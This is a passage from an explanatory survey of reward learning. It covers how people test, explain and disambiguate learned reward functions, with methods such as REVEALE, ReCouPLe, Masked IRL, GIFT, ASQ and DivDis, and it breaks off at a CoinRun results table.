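Two of the three reward the car for driving at someone. B-REX can also get the sign wrong, but nothing pushes it towards a large weight. It might give each feature a weight of −1/3, which still penalises continuing to drive at a dog. The saliency map rules out this mild error but not the severe ones.

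Exact saliency maps led to the same −15.6, so a more careful tester would not have helped. In WaterWorld, saliency maps worked as well as gradients because the agent only had to learn whether the penalty belonged to the water or to its location, and the size of each influence was enough to show which.

### Why 64 rankings instead of seven

The theory predicted that seven rankings would be enough to remove 99% of the possible linear reward functions, but in the experiments the learned reward kept getting better at ranking new trajectories until it had been trained on 64. The prediction assumes that each ranking halves the range of possible weights. A function in the remaining 1% can still misrank some trajectories, particularly when two have nearly equal rewards, so accuracy can keep rising after most wrong functions have been removed.

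The halving assumption is also too optimistic, as the earlier calculation with two weights showed. By that calculation, 64 random rankings would still leave 1/65 of the possible directions, or about 1.5%, whereas the proposition's formula would leave less than one part in 10^19. The formula covers only linear rewards, so it doesn't apply to the 256 rankings in AVNav and CoinRush.

### The tester was probably a program

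Mahmud and colleagues define the tester as "an entity capable of reasoning about reward estimation", which could be a person or a program. Their paper describes no participants, and the amount of feedback makes human testers unlikely. A single explanation method needs 3,840 rankings for each linear task (60 seeds with 64 rankings each) and 15,360 for each nonlinear task (60 seeds with 256 each), or 42,240 across all five tasks. The experimenters knew the true reward functions, so a program could have computed the right explanation and picked whichever of the two offered explanations was closer to it.

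Saisubramanian, one of the three researchers, later wrote in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* (2024) that "a human tester" evaluates the explanations. This fits the method's intended use, but she mentions no experiment with people.

If the tester was a program, the experiments did not test whether a person would misread the numbers, get tired, or judge similarity differently from the algorithm. In AVNav, the tester compares two lists of scores for the current goal, average speed, potholes, mobile reception and accident history, and decides which is closer to the right balance. If each ranking took half a minute, 64 would take 32 minutes and 256 just over two hours. Over that many rankings, a careful person would probably still make a mistake, which the strict rule for linear rewards does not allow for.

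### How well people understand a reward function

Two researchers at MIT, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, have studied how well people understand reward functions after an explanation. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests:

- Participants describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
- They pick the features that the robot uses from a longer list and give each a weight.
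- They choose the best of several trajectories according to the robot's reward.
- They demonstrate the behaviour that they think would earn the most reward.

The score for each of the first two tests is the overlap between the participant and the robot, meaning the number of features and weight comparisons they share divided by the number that either uses. Suppose a car's reward depends on people and dogs, with people weighted more heavily, and a participant thinks it depends on people and plastic bags, again with people weighted more heavily. Between them they use three features and two comparisons, and they share only the feature "people", so the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

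Sanneman and Shah found in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) that showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. They had expected explanations of features and weights to work better in simple tasks, and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones. Abstractions, which combine several features into one broader concept, supported understanding better than the remaining methods. People understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. They also reported a higher workload when given complete or nearly complete information. When the reward was complex, abstractions lowered the workload and people rated them more favourably.

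This is fairly encouraging for REVEALE, since a gradient explanation of a linear reward directly shows its weights. However, participants in such studies try to learn the robot's reward, whereas REVEALE's tester compares it with their own intentions. The tester must also know those intentions precisely enough to say which of two lists of weights is closer to them.

Someone could correctly describe the weights in a car's reward function and still be wrong about which road it will take. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of agreement between a person's and an agent's reward functions. A factor analysis of participants' scores found two components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about the best policy.

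### How much detail to show

Grouping features makes an explanation easier to read but can remove details that a tester needs. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe this choice mathematically. Let X be the features of a state, Y its reward, and Z the group that the explanation assigns it to. A program chooses the groups to maximise

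I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z)

Here I(Y;Z) is the number of bits of information the group contains about the reward, and I(X;Z) is the number it contains about the features. β, which is unrelated to the β in the Bradley-Terry formula, sets the weight given to simplicity. Suppose there are eight equally common types of terrain, four with a reward of 0 and four with a reward of −5. Identifying the exact type takes 3 bits, but sorting the types into "good" and "bad" takes only 1 bit, without losing any information about the reward.

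Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities track what people experience in two tasks, one where an agent crosses a grid and one where it collects coloured samples. In both tasks, people reported a higher workload when the explanations were more complex, and they knew less about the features when the groups predicted the reward less accurately. In the grid task, they also understood the resulting policy less well when the groups were less accurate. The researchers found no significant link between the two in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to visualise.

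The choice of groups matters to a tester looking for errors because a program forms the groups from the learned reward. If a robot gives lava the same reward as grass, the program may put both in one group. The tester can easily spot the error if the display lists "grass, sand, lava" under "harmless", but not if it shows only the word "harmless".

### From an explanation to the agent's behaviour

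People who work with reward functions seem to want more than the function itself. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a user study in which practitioners chose between reward functions, with or without a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories agreed with the practitioner's. Seeing only the reward function was the least-liked condition for 64% of participants. One participant said that the trajectories contained all the information needed to decide, but that working through them on paper would be hard and slow.

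Such a score saves effort, but if the trajectories come from the training data, a data-consistent but wrong reward function gets a perfect score.

Explanations of an agent's actions have had mixed results with non-experts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 participants understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps of what the agent focused on, bars that broke down its predicted future reward by type, both, or neither. Only seeing both produced a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

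*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out which of four goals an agent had been trained to pursue. With SARFA, a kind of saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought an agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. The map may look much the same whether an agent seeks an enemy or avoids it, the same ambiguity that misled the car in DogWalk. People recognised "lose a life" more easily when they saw the agent's predicted future rewards, because it was the only goal with negative rewards.

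### Counterfactual trajectories

People may find it easier to compare two pieces of behaviour than to read scores for features. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) pair part of an agent's trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state but follows different actions. The explanation shows both, along with the average reward the learned function gives each. In their example, a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving, so a user might guess that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

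A program searches for alternatives that do well on six criteria:

- The two rewards differ greatly.
- The two trajectories are otherwise similar.
- The pair differs from those already shown.
- It starts at a moment when the policy strongly favours some actions.
- The alternative has a high learned reward, so that the agent might plausibly choose it.
- Both trajectories are short.

Wehner and colleagues tested this in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. They learned the reward from 1,000 expert trajectories using AIRL, which Fu and colleagues had tested in changing mazes. A neural network stood in for the human user. It received 46 hand-made features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from an object, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards of new ones.

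The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned rewards, so they accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. Pairs from the most thorough search led to better predictions than pairs from a simpler search, and random pairs led to much worse predictions. The most thorough search took about 15 seconds per pair, and the simpler one took about 5.

A large difference in reward was the criterion most strongly linked to good predictions, and shortness was hardly linked to them. Wehner and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, and they caution that this ranking may not hold for people, who can consider only a few features at once. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives some reason for optimism. It compared several kinds of explanation in teams of people and computer agents and found benefits from counterfactual ones, though it did not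 test explanations of learned reward functions.

A counterfactual trajectory can reveal a wrong reward only if the agent's actions can reach a situation that the reward misjudges. The feeding robot of Tien and colleagues could have moved its spoon behind the patient's head, and the high reward for doing so would have exposed the error. But if a trajectory starts with a person walking dogs, no action by the car will make the person disappear. The method would need a starting state with a dog alone, so someone must already have thought of that case.

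### When an explanation misdescribes the reward function

All this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the reward function actually works. Apart from the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved, a gradient can mislead about the very scene that it is meant to explain. Let p and d be 1 when a person or a dog is in the road and 0 otherwise, and suppose a network has learned the following reward for driving on:

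R = −5p − 5d − 10p(1 − p)

The last term is zero whenever p is 0 or 1, so the function gives the same correct rewards as −5p − 5d in every scene that can occur. Yet with both a person and a dog in the road, its gradient is (+5, −5), so a tester would reject it because it seems to reward the car for driving at people. The gradient measures how the reward would change if p fell slightly below 1, which can't happen because a person is either in the road or not.

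Recomputing the reward without the person would show the true influence of −5. Michaud and colleagues ran a check of this kind in a 2020 study, which Wehner and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work to theirs. They examined a learned reward network by using gradients and by covering up parts of the input. When they found apparent flaws, they altered the inputs by hand to see whether the flaws were real. The drawback is again that someone has to choose which alterations to try.

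Wehner and colleagues also mention reward functions that are easier to read, such as decision trees. People can inspect the rules in these functions without an attribution method, but restricting a reward function to such a form can lower performance.

### Detecting a wrong reward without repairing it

Value alignment verification, which Brown, Schneider and Niekum proposed in 2021, aims to check with as few questions as possible whether an agent's values match a person's. According to Mahmud and colleagues, it tests the agent's reward weights, the weights of its value function (which estimates future reward), or its rankings of trajectories. It can detect a wrong reward function but not correct it, whereas REVEALE uses a failed test to improve the reward function.

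Mahmud and colleagues add that this kind of verification can check the value function only in situations from training. In the car example, all four candidate functions would pass a test that used only trips past a person with dogs. The criticism seems weaker when an agent reveals the weights of a linear reward, because those weights determine its reward in every situation.

REVEALE trains on the tester's verdicts, so a neural network's explanations can come to satisfy the tester at the tested states while its reward stays wrong elsewhere. Passing the test after this training is therefore weaker evidence than passing at the first attempt. A test used only for detection avoids this problem, so a tester could keep some states out of training for a final check. Mahmud and colleagues measured the result in separate test environments with known rewards, but someone using the method on a real task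 would not have these.

### Explaining what the robot is unsure about

The most direct recent evidence that explanations help people teach a reward comes from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where the robot gives the explanation instead of the person. The robot explains which features it is uncertain about, and the person compares two trajectories as usual. Suppose a user is teaching a robot to carry coffee and neglects the robot's distance from people. The robot detects this from the demonstrations, shows two trajectories that differ in that distance, and asks the user to focus on it.

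Users can give these explanations without reading or ranking a list of weights. In a user study, the explanations significantly improved recovery of the intended reward. An initial distribution over reward functions that treated the neglected features as unknown also significantly improved it, and each made the other more effective.

The method still depends on people following the explanation. When the robot asks someone to focus on certain features, it sets the influence of all the others to zero in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose it asks a user to focus on distance from people, but the user rejects a trajectory because it passes too close to a laptop. The robot will attribute that choice to distance from people and may learn the wrong weight for it.

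## What do stated reasons and targeted questions add?

A stated reason can show an agent which of several features matters when they always occur together in its data. In REVEALE, the agent explains its reward and a tester judges the explanation. In other methods, the person gives the reason, or the agent names what it is unsure about for the person to address. In the car example, a driver who stops for a person with dogs and adds "I would stop for the dogs too" rules out two of the four reward functions. But the driver might say only "there was a person", which is true but doesn't show whether dogs matter.

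### Asking which feature mattered

The simplest way to collect reasons is to let people choose from a list. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two driving trajectories, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for the difference. The reward was a weighted sum of seven hand-made features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The program assumed that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

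P(naming feature f) ∝ exp(β · weight of f · size of the difference in f)

For example, two trajectories might differ by 3 units in distance from other cars and by 1 unit in speed. If both weights are 1 and β = 1, a person names distance 88% of the time. If the weight on distance is 0.2 instead, and the weight on speed is still 1, they name it 40% of the time. An answer of "distance" therefore multiplies the odds of the first set of weights over the second by 2.2.

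In simulations, the extra question significantly lowered regret for the same number of queries. In a small pilot study, people also made more accurate comparisons when they were asked the extra question. The estimated β was 1.6 without the question and 5.65 with it, so for a reward difference of 0.5, the chance of choosing the better trajectory would rise from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues suggest that the comparisons may have been easier, because their program selects pairs that differ in only a few features when it also asks for a reason. In a later laboratory study, people preferred the driving style learned with the extra question.

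In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) have people compare individual features as well as whole examples, asking, for example, "Do you prefer the size of mushroom A or mushroom B?" They also ask which features mattered, and treat any unmentioned feature as irrelevant to that choice. This lets a program create new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features. If someone prefers a mushroom with features (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) because of the first feature (say, its poison content), the program adds a comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce 31 new comparisons.

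In tests on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, combining comparisons of whole examples with the added comparisons worked better than using either alone. A user study found no significant increase in effort.

Both methods require someone to list the features in advance, and both assume that the reward is a sum over them. *Tell my why*, an anonymous workshop paper, avoids the list by letting people mark the important moments in a trajectory, much as Wu and colleagues had people mark passages of a language model's text. Training then pushes the reward model's gradients to be largest at the marked moments. This clearly sped up learning in one of three simulated robot tasks, with a program replacing the human rater. But marking the moment when a car meets a person with a dog doesn't show whether the person or the dog mattered.

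### Turning a stated reason into a direction

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ReCouPLe, a method that accepts reasons written as ordinary phrases and needs no list of features. In the paper's example, a robot arm should pick up a box large enough to hold toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model that uses only colour makes no mistakes in training.

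The method represents both phrases and trajectories as embeddings, lists of numbers that we can picture as arrows in a space with many dimensions. It computes the reward as follows:

1. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns the description of the task into an arrow θ and the stated reason into an arrow ψ.
2. A neural network, the only part that learns, turns the trajectory into an arrow φ.
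3. The reward is the dot product φ · θ, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.
4. The program splits φ into a part along the reason, φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and a remainder at right angles to it, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.
5. The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ.

Training then uses three losses. The reason loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, which trains the part of the reward along the reason to predict the person's choice by itself.

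A consistency loss keeps the remainder, r⊥, from explaining the choice instead. The stricter version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises the squared difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, encourages the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥, and adds an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward.

The last loss applies when r∥ makes up more than a set share of the reward. It leaves room for the rest of the reward to represent other useful information about the task.

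This example of the method uses only two dimensions, size and colour. In one task, a robot learns to pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red. In the other, it learns to place the larger of two cubes in a bin, and the larger cube is always blue. The reason given is always "the cube is larger", which has the arrow (1, 0). The tasks have the arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which agree on size but differ in the second number because the verbs differ. The network turns each trajectory into (a·size, b·red), and training can change only a and b. Size is 1 for the larger cube and 0 for the smaller, and red is 1 for a red cube and 0 for a blue one.

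The reward is then a·size + b·red for picking and a·size − b·red for placing. In both tasks, the larger cube beats the smaller one by a + b in training, and by a − b if the colours are swapped. Ordinary comparisons determine only the sum, as they did for the person and the dog. Adding the second task doesn't help, because the model can reward red when picking and blue when placing. ReCouPLe's losses separate the two numbers, since the difference in r∥ depends only on a and the difference in r⊥ only on b:

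| Learned numbers | Lead of the larger cube in training | Reason loss | Consistency loss (EC) | Lead after a colour swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 3 | 4 | 0.31 | 9 | −2 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 4 | 0.13 | 4 | 0 |
| a = 4, b = 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 4 |

All three models predict the training choices with 98% probability. After the swap, the first model gives the larger cube a 12% chance of being preferred, while the last still gives it 98%.

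This example assumes that the network encodes size along the arrow for "the cube is larger". The language model fixes the phrase's direction, but the network learns from the comparisons where to place each trajectory. If the robot learned only the picking task, the network could put redness on the first axis and all the losses would be just as low. With one task and one reason, r∥ is φ · ψ multiplied by a constant, so the reason loss is an ordinary preference loss and the words add no information about which feature matters.

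The placing task prevents this mistake, because if the first number measured redness, r∥ would favour the smaller cube in that task. The reason therefore helps because the two tasks share it but have different misleading features. The network might still rely on those features if it can recognise the task from the robot's movements and record redness for one task and blueness for the other.

### Swapped colours and a new task

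Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on four simulated tasks with two cubes. The larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward preferred the trajectory that handled the larger cube. The inputs were either camera images or the cubes' measured sizes, colours and positions. The table averages their results over the tasks in each experiment.

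| Method | Measurements, 2 tasks | Measurements, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, tasks trained together | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reason as an extra loss, without splitting the reward | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |

Before the swap, nearly all the models were almost perfect. Afterwards, ReCouPLe-EC had or shared the highest accuracy in every setting, but with measurements and four tasks it beat ordinary comparisons by less than two percentage points. Its largest gains came with camera images, where colour misled the other models most. An image-based model trained only on comparisons for the pulling task chose the larger cube 5.3% of the time after the swap.

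Splitting the reward mattered more than having the reasons. Without the consistency loss, the average for two tasks with measurements fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the result for comparisons alone. All the models with reasons learned at least two tasks together, so the experiments don't show how ReCouPLe performs when a single task leaves size and colour completely confounded.

In a second experiment, a robot learned to push an object, to push it past a wall, and to lift it over a wall. The researchers then tested the reward on lifting an object with no wall, without collecting any new comparisons. ReCouPLe-EC ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly and ReCouPLe-IC 62.7%. Training on comparisons alone gave 54.7%, and guessing would give 50%. The test set had only 100 pairs for the new task, so the margin of error is several points. Even on the similar training task with a wall, no method exceeded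 66%.

Accuracy on such shifted tests may predict behaviour better than accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source, which Tien and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of how their policies behaved. In this set of tasks, accuracy on the shifted tests had a correlation of 0.92 with the success rate of policies trained on the learned rewards.

A program, rather than people, supplied all the reasons. For the cubes, it attached the same phrase to every comparison. For the other tasks, it chose from 15 phrases, such as "lifts puck cleanly", favouring those that described the part of the true reward that contributed most to the preference. ReCouPLe worked with some variety in this artificial data. Its accuracy on picking after the colour swap rose from 82.0% to 86.7% with 16 paraphrases of the cube reason, and fell to 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. Hwang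 and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

### Instructions that show what to ignore

An instruction can also reveal which parts of a scene are irrelevant. If someone guides a robot arm around a laptop and says "Stay away from the laptop", the position of a nearby person probably doesn't explain the path. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), by a different team whose first author is also called Hwang, builds on this idea. It describes each state with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, laptop and table. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the instruction to mark each number as relevant or irrelevant, and these marks form the mask.

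The reward model then trains on two losses. The first is the usual maximum-entropy IRL loss. The second penalises any change in the reward when random noise between 0 and 1 is added to each irrelevant feature in turn. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this noise changes it by half the size of the feature's weight on average, so the second loss works like a penalty on the weights of irrelevant features.

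Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but it deletes useful information when the mask is wrong, whereas a penalty lets the demonstrations outweigh the mistake. In simulation, setting numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially with many demonstrations. *Masked IRL* remained reliable with both kinds of mask, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations to reach similar accuracy to a model that received the instruction but no mask.

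The demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mask only if they contain evidence against it. In the two-weight car example, they determine only that the weights for a person and a dog add up to −10. If the language model wrongly marks the dog as irrelevant, even a tiny penalty on the dog's weight moves the whole −10 to the person, because the weights fit the demonstrations equally well either way. The car then drives past a lone dog.

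Instructions are often vague, too. Someone may say only "Stay away" or "Table". *Masked IRL* has another language model, GPT-5, suggest clearer instructions based on the original instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's endpoints. If the demonstration bends away from the table, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the table". The correct instruction was among GPT-5's suggestions 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. The team then trained the reward models on suggestions from the most accurate round, which makes the reward models' results somewhat optimistic.

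Clarifying an instruction helped the masks in one respect and slightly hurt them in another:

| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified by the language model | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

With clear instructions, the masks never removed anything relevant. With clarified instructions, they removed more irrelevant numbers than with vague instructions, but they still removed about 12% of the relevant numbers. Removing a relevant number is more dangerous than keeping an irrelevant one, because it pushes the reward model to ignore something the person cares about.

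Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a physical robot. Compared with the model that received no mask, *Masked IRL* reduced regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with masks from the language model, so errors in the language model's masks removed about a quarter of the benefit. Two experts gave these demonstrations while following assigned preferences, so the study doesn't show how well the method would learn what people want when they use their own words.

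### Carrying a reward to new objects

A language model can also help when an object was missing from the training data. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, give the example of a robot that learns to pack a paintbrush for an art class and later encounters modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The toothbrush has the most similar name and the scrubber looks most like a paintbrush, but the clay is what the person would want. In their method, the person never states this purpose. A language model infers it from demonstrations:

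1. It compares text descriptions of the preferred trajectories with ordinary ones, such as the shortest paths, and suggests an intent such as "pack art supplies".
2. It uses the intent to match each new object to one from training, or labels it a distractor. The clay, for example, matches the paintbrush.
3. The robot evaluates the new scene as if it contained the matched objects, using the old reward function without retraining.

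Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. GIFT ranked more pairs of trajectories correctly than matching objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that was given no inferred intent. It improved on the next best method by 7% in the two simpler tasks and by 20% in the two harder ones. On a physical robot, it also favoured packing the clay over the distractors.

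GIFT also includes a mathematical bound on the error from matching. If the learned reward changes gradually as objects become less similar in relation to the intent, replacing an object with a close match changes its reward only slightly. But the bound compares the result with the learned reward for the new scene, not with what the person wants. If the learned reward for clay is arbitrary, staying close to it doesn't help. GIFT therefore depends on the language model inferring the right intent and finding the right matches.

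In the car example, the language model could infer from the recordings that the driver wants to avoid hitting living things. GIFT would then match a lone dog to the person with dogs, and the car would stop. It could equally infer that the driver gives way to pedestrians and treat the dog as a distractor. Both intents fit every recording, so the choice between them depends on the language model's expectations about people. Amin and colleagues note that the inferred intents can vary unpredictably in how general they are, and that GIFT cannot abstain when it is unsure.

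### Features that people neglect to demonstrate

Someone may care about a feature and still demonstrate it badly, like the user in the earlier example who neglected the robot's distance from people while teaching it to carry coffee. The robot couldn't tell from the demonstrations whether that distance was unimportant or the user just wasn't paying attention to it, so it asked for a comparison. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a version of this approach, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), that asks for new demonstrations instead.

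Most IRL methods use a single β for how reliably a person's behaviour follows their reward. ASQ gives each feature its own:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is a feature's total over the trajectory, θ is its weight in the person's reward, and β measures how consistently the person attends to it. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour, so the demonstrations are the same whether the person gives a feature no weight or never attends to it.

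ASQ uses how much each feature varies in the demonstrations to identify features the person may have neglected. Before it receives any demonstrations, it simulates people attending to each possible subset of the features and records each feature's typical variance when people attend to it and when they don't. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the real demonstrations.

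For example, distance from a laptop on the table might have a typical variance of 1 when people attend to it and 4 when they ignore it. Under a chi-squared model like the one ASQ uses, a variance of 3 across ten demonstrations is about 49 times more probable if people are ignoring the distance than if they are attending to it. With even prior odds, that gives a 98% chance that they are ignoring it. A variance of 2 is only 1.7 times more probable if they are ignoring it.

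High variance can result from either neglect or indifference, so the robot says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests demonstrations that address this feature. When it learns from these new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the rest. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

In simulation, a robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, ASQ's requests led to better rewards than requests about random features in all four cases. ASQ also did better when they neglected two, though by varying amounts.

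The detection step can miss a feature that hardly varies because the situation never tested it. If dogs always cross with people and the driver always stops at about the same distance, the distance from dogs has low variance, so ASQ would classify dogs as something the driver attends to and would not ask about them. That may be correct, but the recordings still wouldn't show how much weight the driver gives a lone dog.

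Merker and colleagues then tested the requests with 12 people and a physical robot arm. Participants knew all four of the task's goals in advance. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either said nothing more, showed them its current behaviour, or named the neglected feature. The researchers always supplied the correct feature, so the study tested the explanation but not the detection step.

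| What the robot did first | Change in normalised reward | Reported workload | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation led to a significantly better reward, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories. Neither workload nor preference differed significantly between the conditions.

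Most of the improvement came from the different β values. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the change after an explanation was −0.017, about as bad as in the other conditions. When they applied ASQ's weights in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But the robot would not normally have the information to choose which feature to weight unless it had directed people's attention to that feature.

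The explanations changed what people demonstrated. Participants who received them overwhelmingly said they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the problem. After an explanation, participants also controlled the other features less carefully. If the robot doesn't account for this, it will underestimate how much those features matter.

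### True reasons that leave something out

A driver who stops for a person and a dog may say, "I stopped because there was a person." This can be true even if the driver also cares about dogs. Either one was reason enough to stop, so the driver had no particular reason to mention the dog. A method that treats unmentioned features as irrelevant can then learn a reward that wrongly ignores dogs, even though the explanation was true.

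Peng and colleagues' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the driver prefers stopping to driving past a person and a dog, and names the person as the reason. The program swaps the values for the unmentioned dog between the two options, so driving past a lone dog now beats driving past a lone person. That may be correct if people matter more. But if the driver names the person every time, this comparison always has the same result, and under the Bradley-Terry formula such consistent choices imply a large difference in reward. If the two weights add up to −10, giving this result a 99% probability requires about −7.3 for the person and −2.7 for the dog, while a 99.99% probability requires about −9.6 and −0.4. More answers of the same kind eventually make the dog's weight positive.

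ReCouPLe-EC has a similar weakness because it penalises every difference in reward that lies outside the stated reason. If someone mainly wants the larger cube but also likes red, the learned reward would lose the preference for red, which matters when both cubes are the same size. ReCouPLe-IC can keep that preference as long as size has more influence. Some of the artificial reasons in the pushing and lifting tasks were similarly incomplete, each naming only one part of a reward that had several. ReCouPLe still helped there, but the experiments didn't cover people who consistently leave out the same thing.

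People also can't always give a useful reason. Basu and colleagues let them answer "I don't know", and the program then learns only from the comparison. This is safer than forcing them to choose a reason, but it doesn't help when someone confidently gives an incomplete answer.

When a person leaves something unsaid, a language model can fill the gap with what people usually want. This works if the person is typical in that respect. For instance, before ASQ looks for neglected features, it prompts GPT-5.2 to judge whether "a typical human" would consider each feature necessary for the task, and to answer no if this is unclear. ASQ never asks the user about a feature that gets a no, so a user with an unusual reason to keep the coffee away from a bowl may have no chance to say so.

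The simulations could not measure this drawback because the simulated users' preferences always agreed with common sense. The laptop, table, person and tilt of the cup all mattered to these users, while the apple, bowl, fork and marker never did. GIFT's tasks also had conventional goals, such as packing art supplies and keeping liquids away from electronics. A harder test would include people whose preferences differ from the language model's predictions.

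Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations. Amin and colleagues propose asking the user more questions when the inferred intent is uncertain. Such questions would let a person correct the language model before its guess affects the reward. But asking the driver "Do dogs matter?" might not reveal whether they matter without a person present. Asking "Would you stop for a dog on its own?" would distinguish between the car's reward functions, but to ask it, the program must first detect that its recordings never show a dog alone.

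## What can be done with several reward functions that all fit the data?

One way to find gaps in the recordings is to keep several reward functions that fit them and look for situations where the functions disagree. If a person is available, the agent can ask about those situations. Otherwise, it can look for behaviour that scores well on average across the functions, or acceptably under whichever function scores it lowest.

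B-REX produces such a collection for linear reward functions by sampling their weights. With neural networks, engineers often train several from different random starts, as they do with reward models for language models, but the networks tend to rely on the same shortcut. Some researchers therefore train them to disagree with each other.

### Two heads and a set of unlabelled examples

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes DivDis, a two-stage method that trains one neural network with several outputs, or heads. DivDis requires labelled examples in which the misleading features always agree and unlabelled examples in which they sometimes don't.

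1. Every head learns to predict the labels of the labelled examples. On the unlabelled ones, training penalises the heads for making predictions that carry information about each other.
2. The program finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

The first stage minimises a sum of three losses:

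L = L_labels + λ₁ · L_MI + λ₂ · L_reg

L_labels is the ordinary prediction error. L_MI is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how many bits of information one head's prediction gives about the other's. L_reg discourages trivial solutions, such as a head that predicts the same label for everything.

Suppose the car's labelled recordings show empty roads, where the driver drives on, and people with dogs, where the driver stops. A roadside camera supplies unlabelled pictures of four scenes in equal numbers: an empty road, a person with a dog, a person alone and a dog alone. If both heads learn to detect people, each head's prediction determines the other's, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head detects people and the other detects dogs, their predictions are independent and the mutual information is zero. Training therefore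 favours the second pair, whose heads disagree about the person alone and the dog alone, the two scenes missing from the recordings.

DivDis works with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A reward function that takes only two values, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else, is a classifier, so the same idea can apply to rewards.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a game called CoinRun. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

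Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, treated this as a choice between two reward functions. Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a goal to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. The team's algorithm for concept extrapolation, ACE, worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, where it could see which situations earned a reward.
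2. It explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, saving images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave high rewards at the right-hand end and the other at the coin.
4. An overseer compared an image that scored highly under one function with an image that scored highly under the other, and picked the one that showed the real goal.
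5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the overseer's choice and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% | – |
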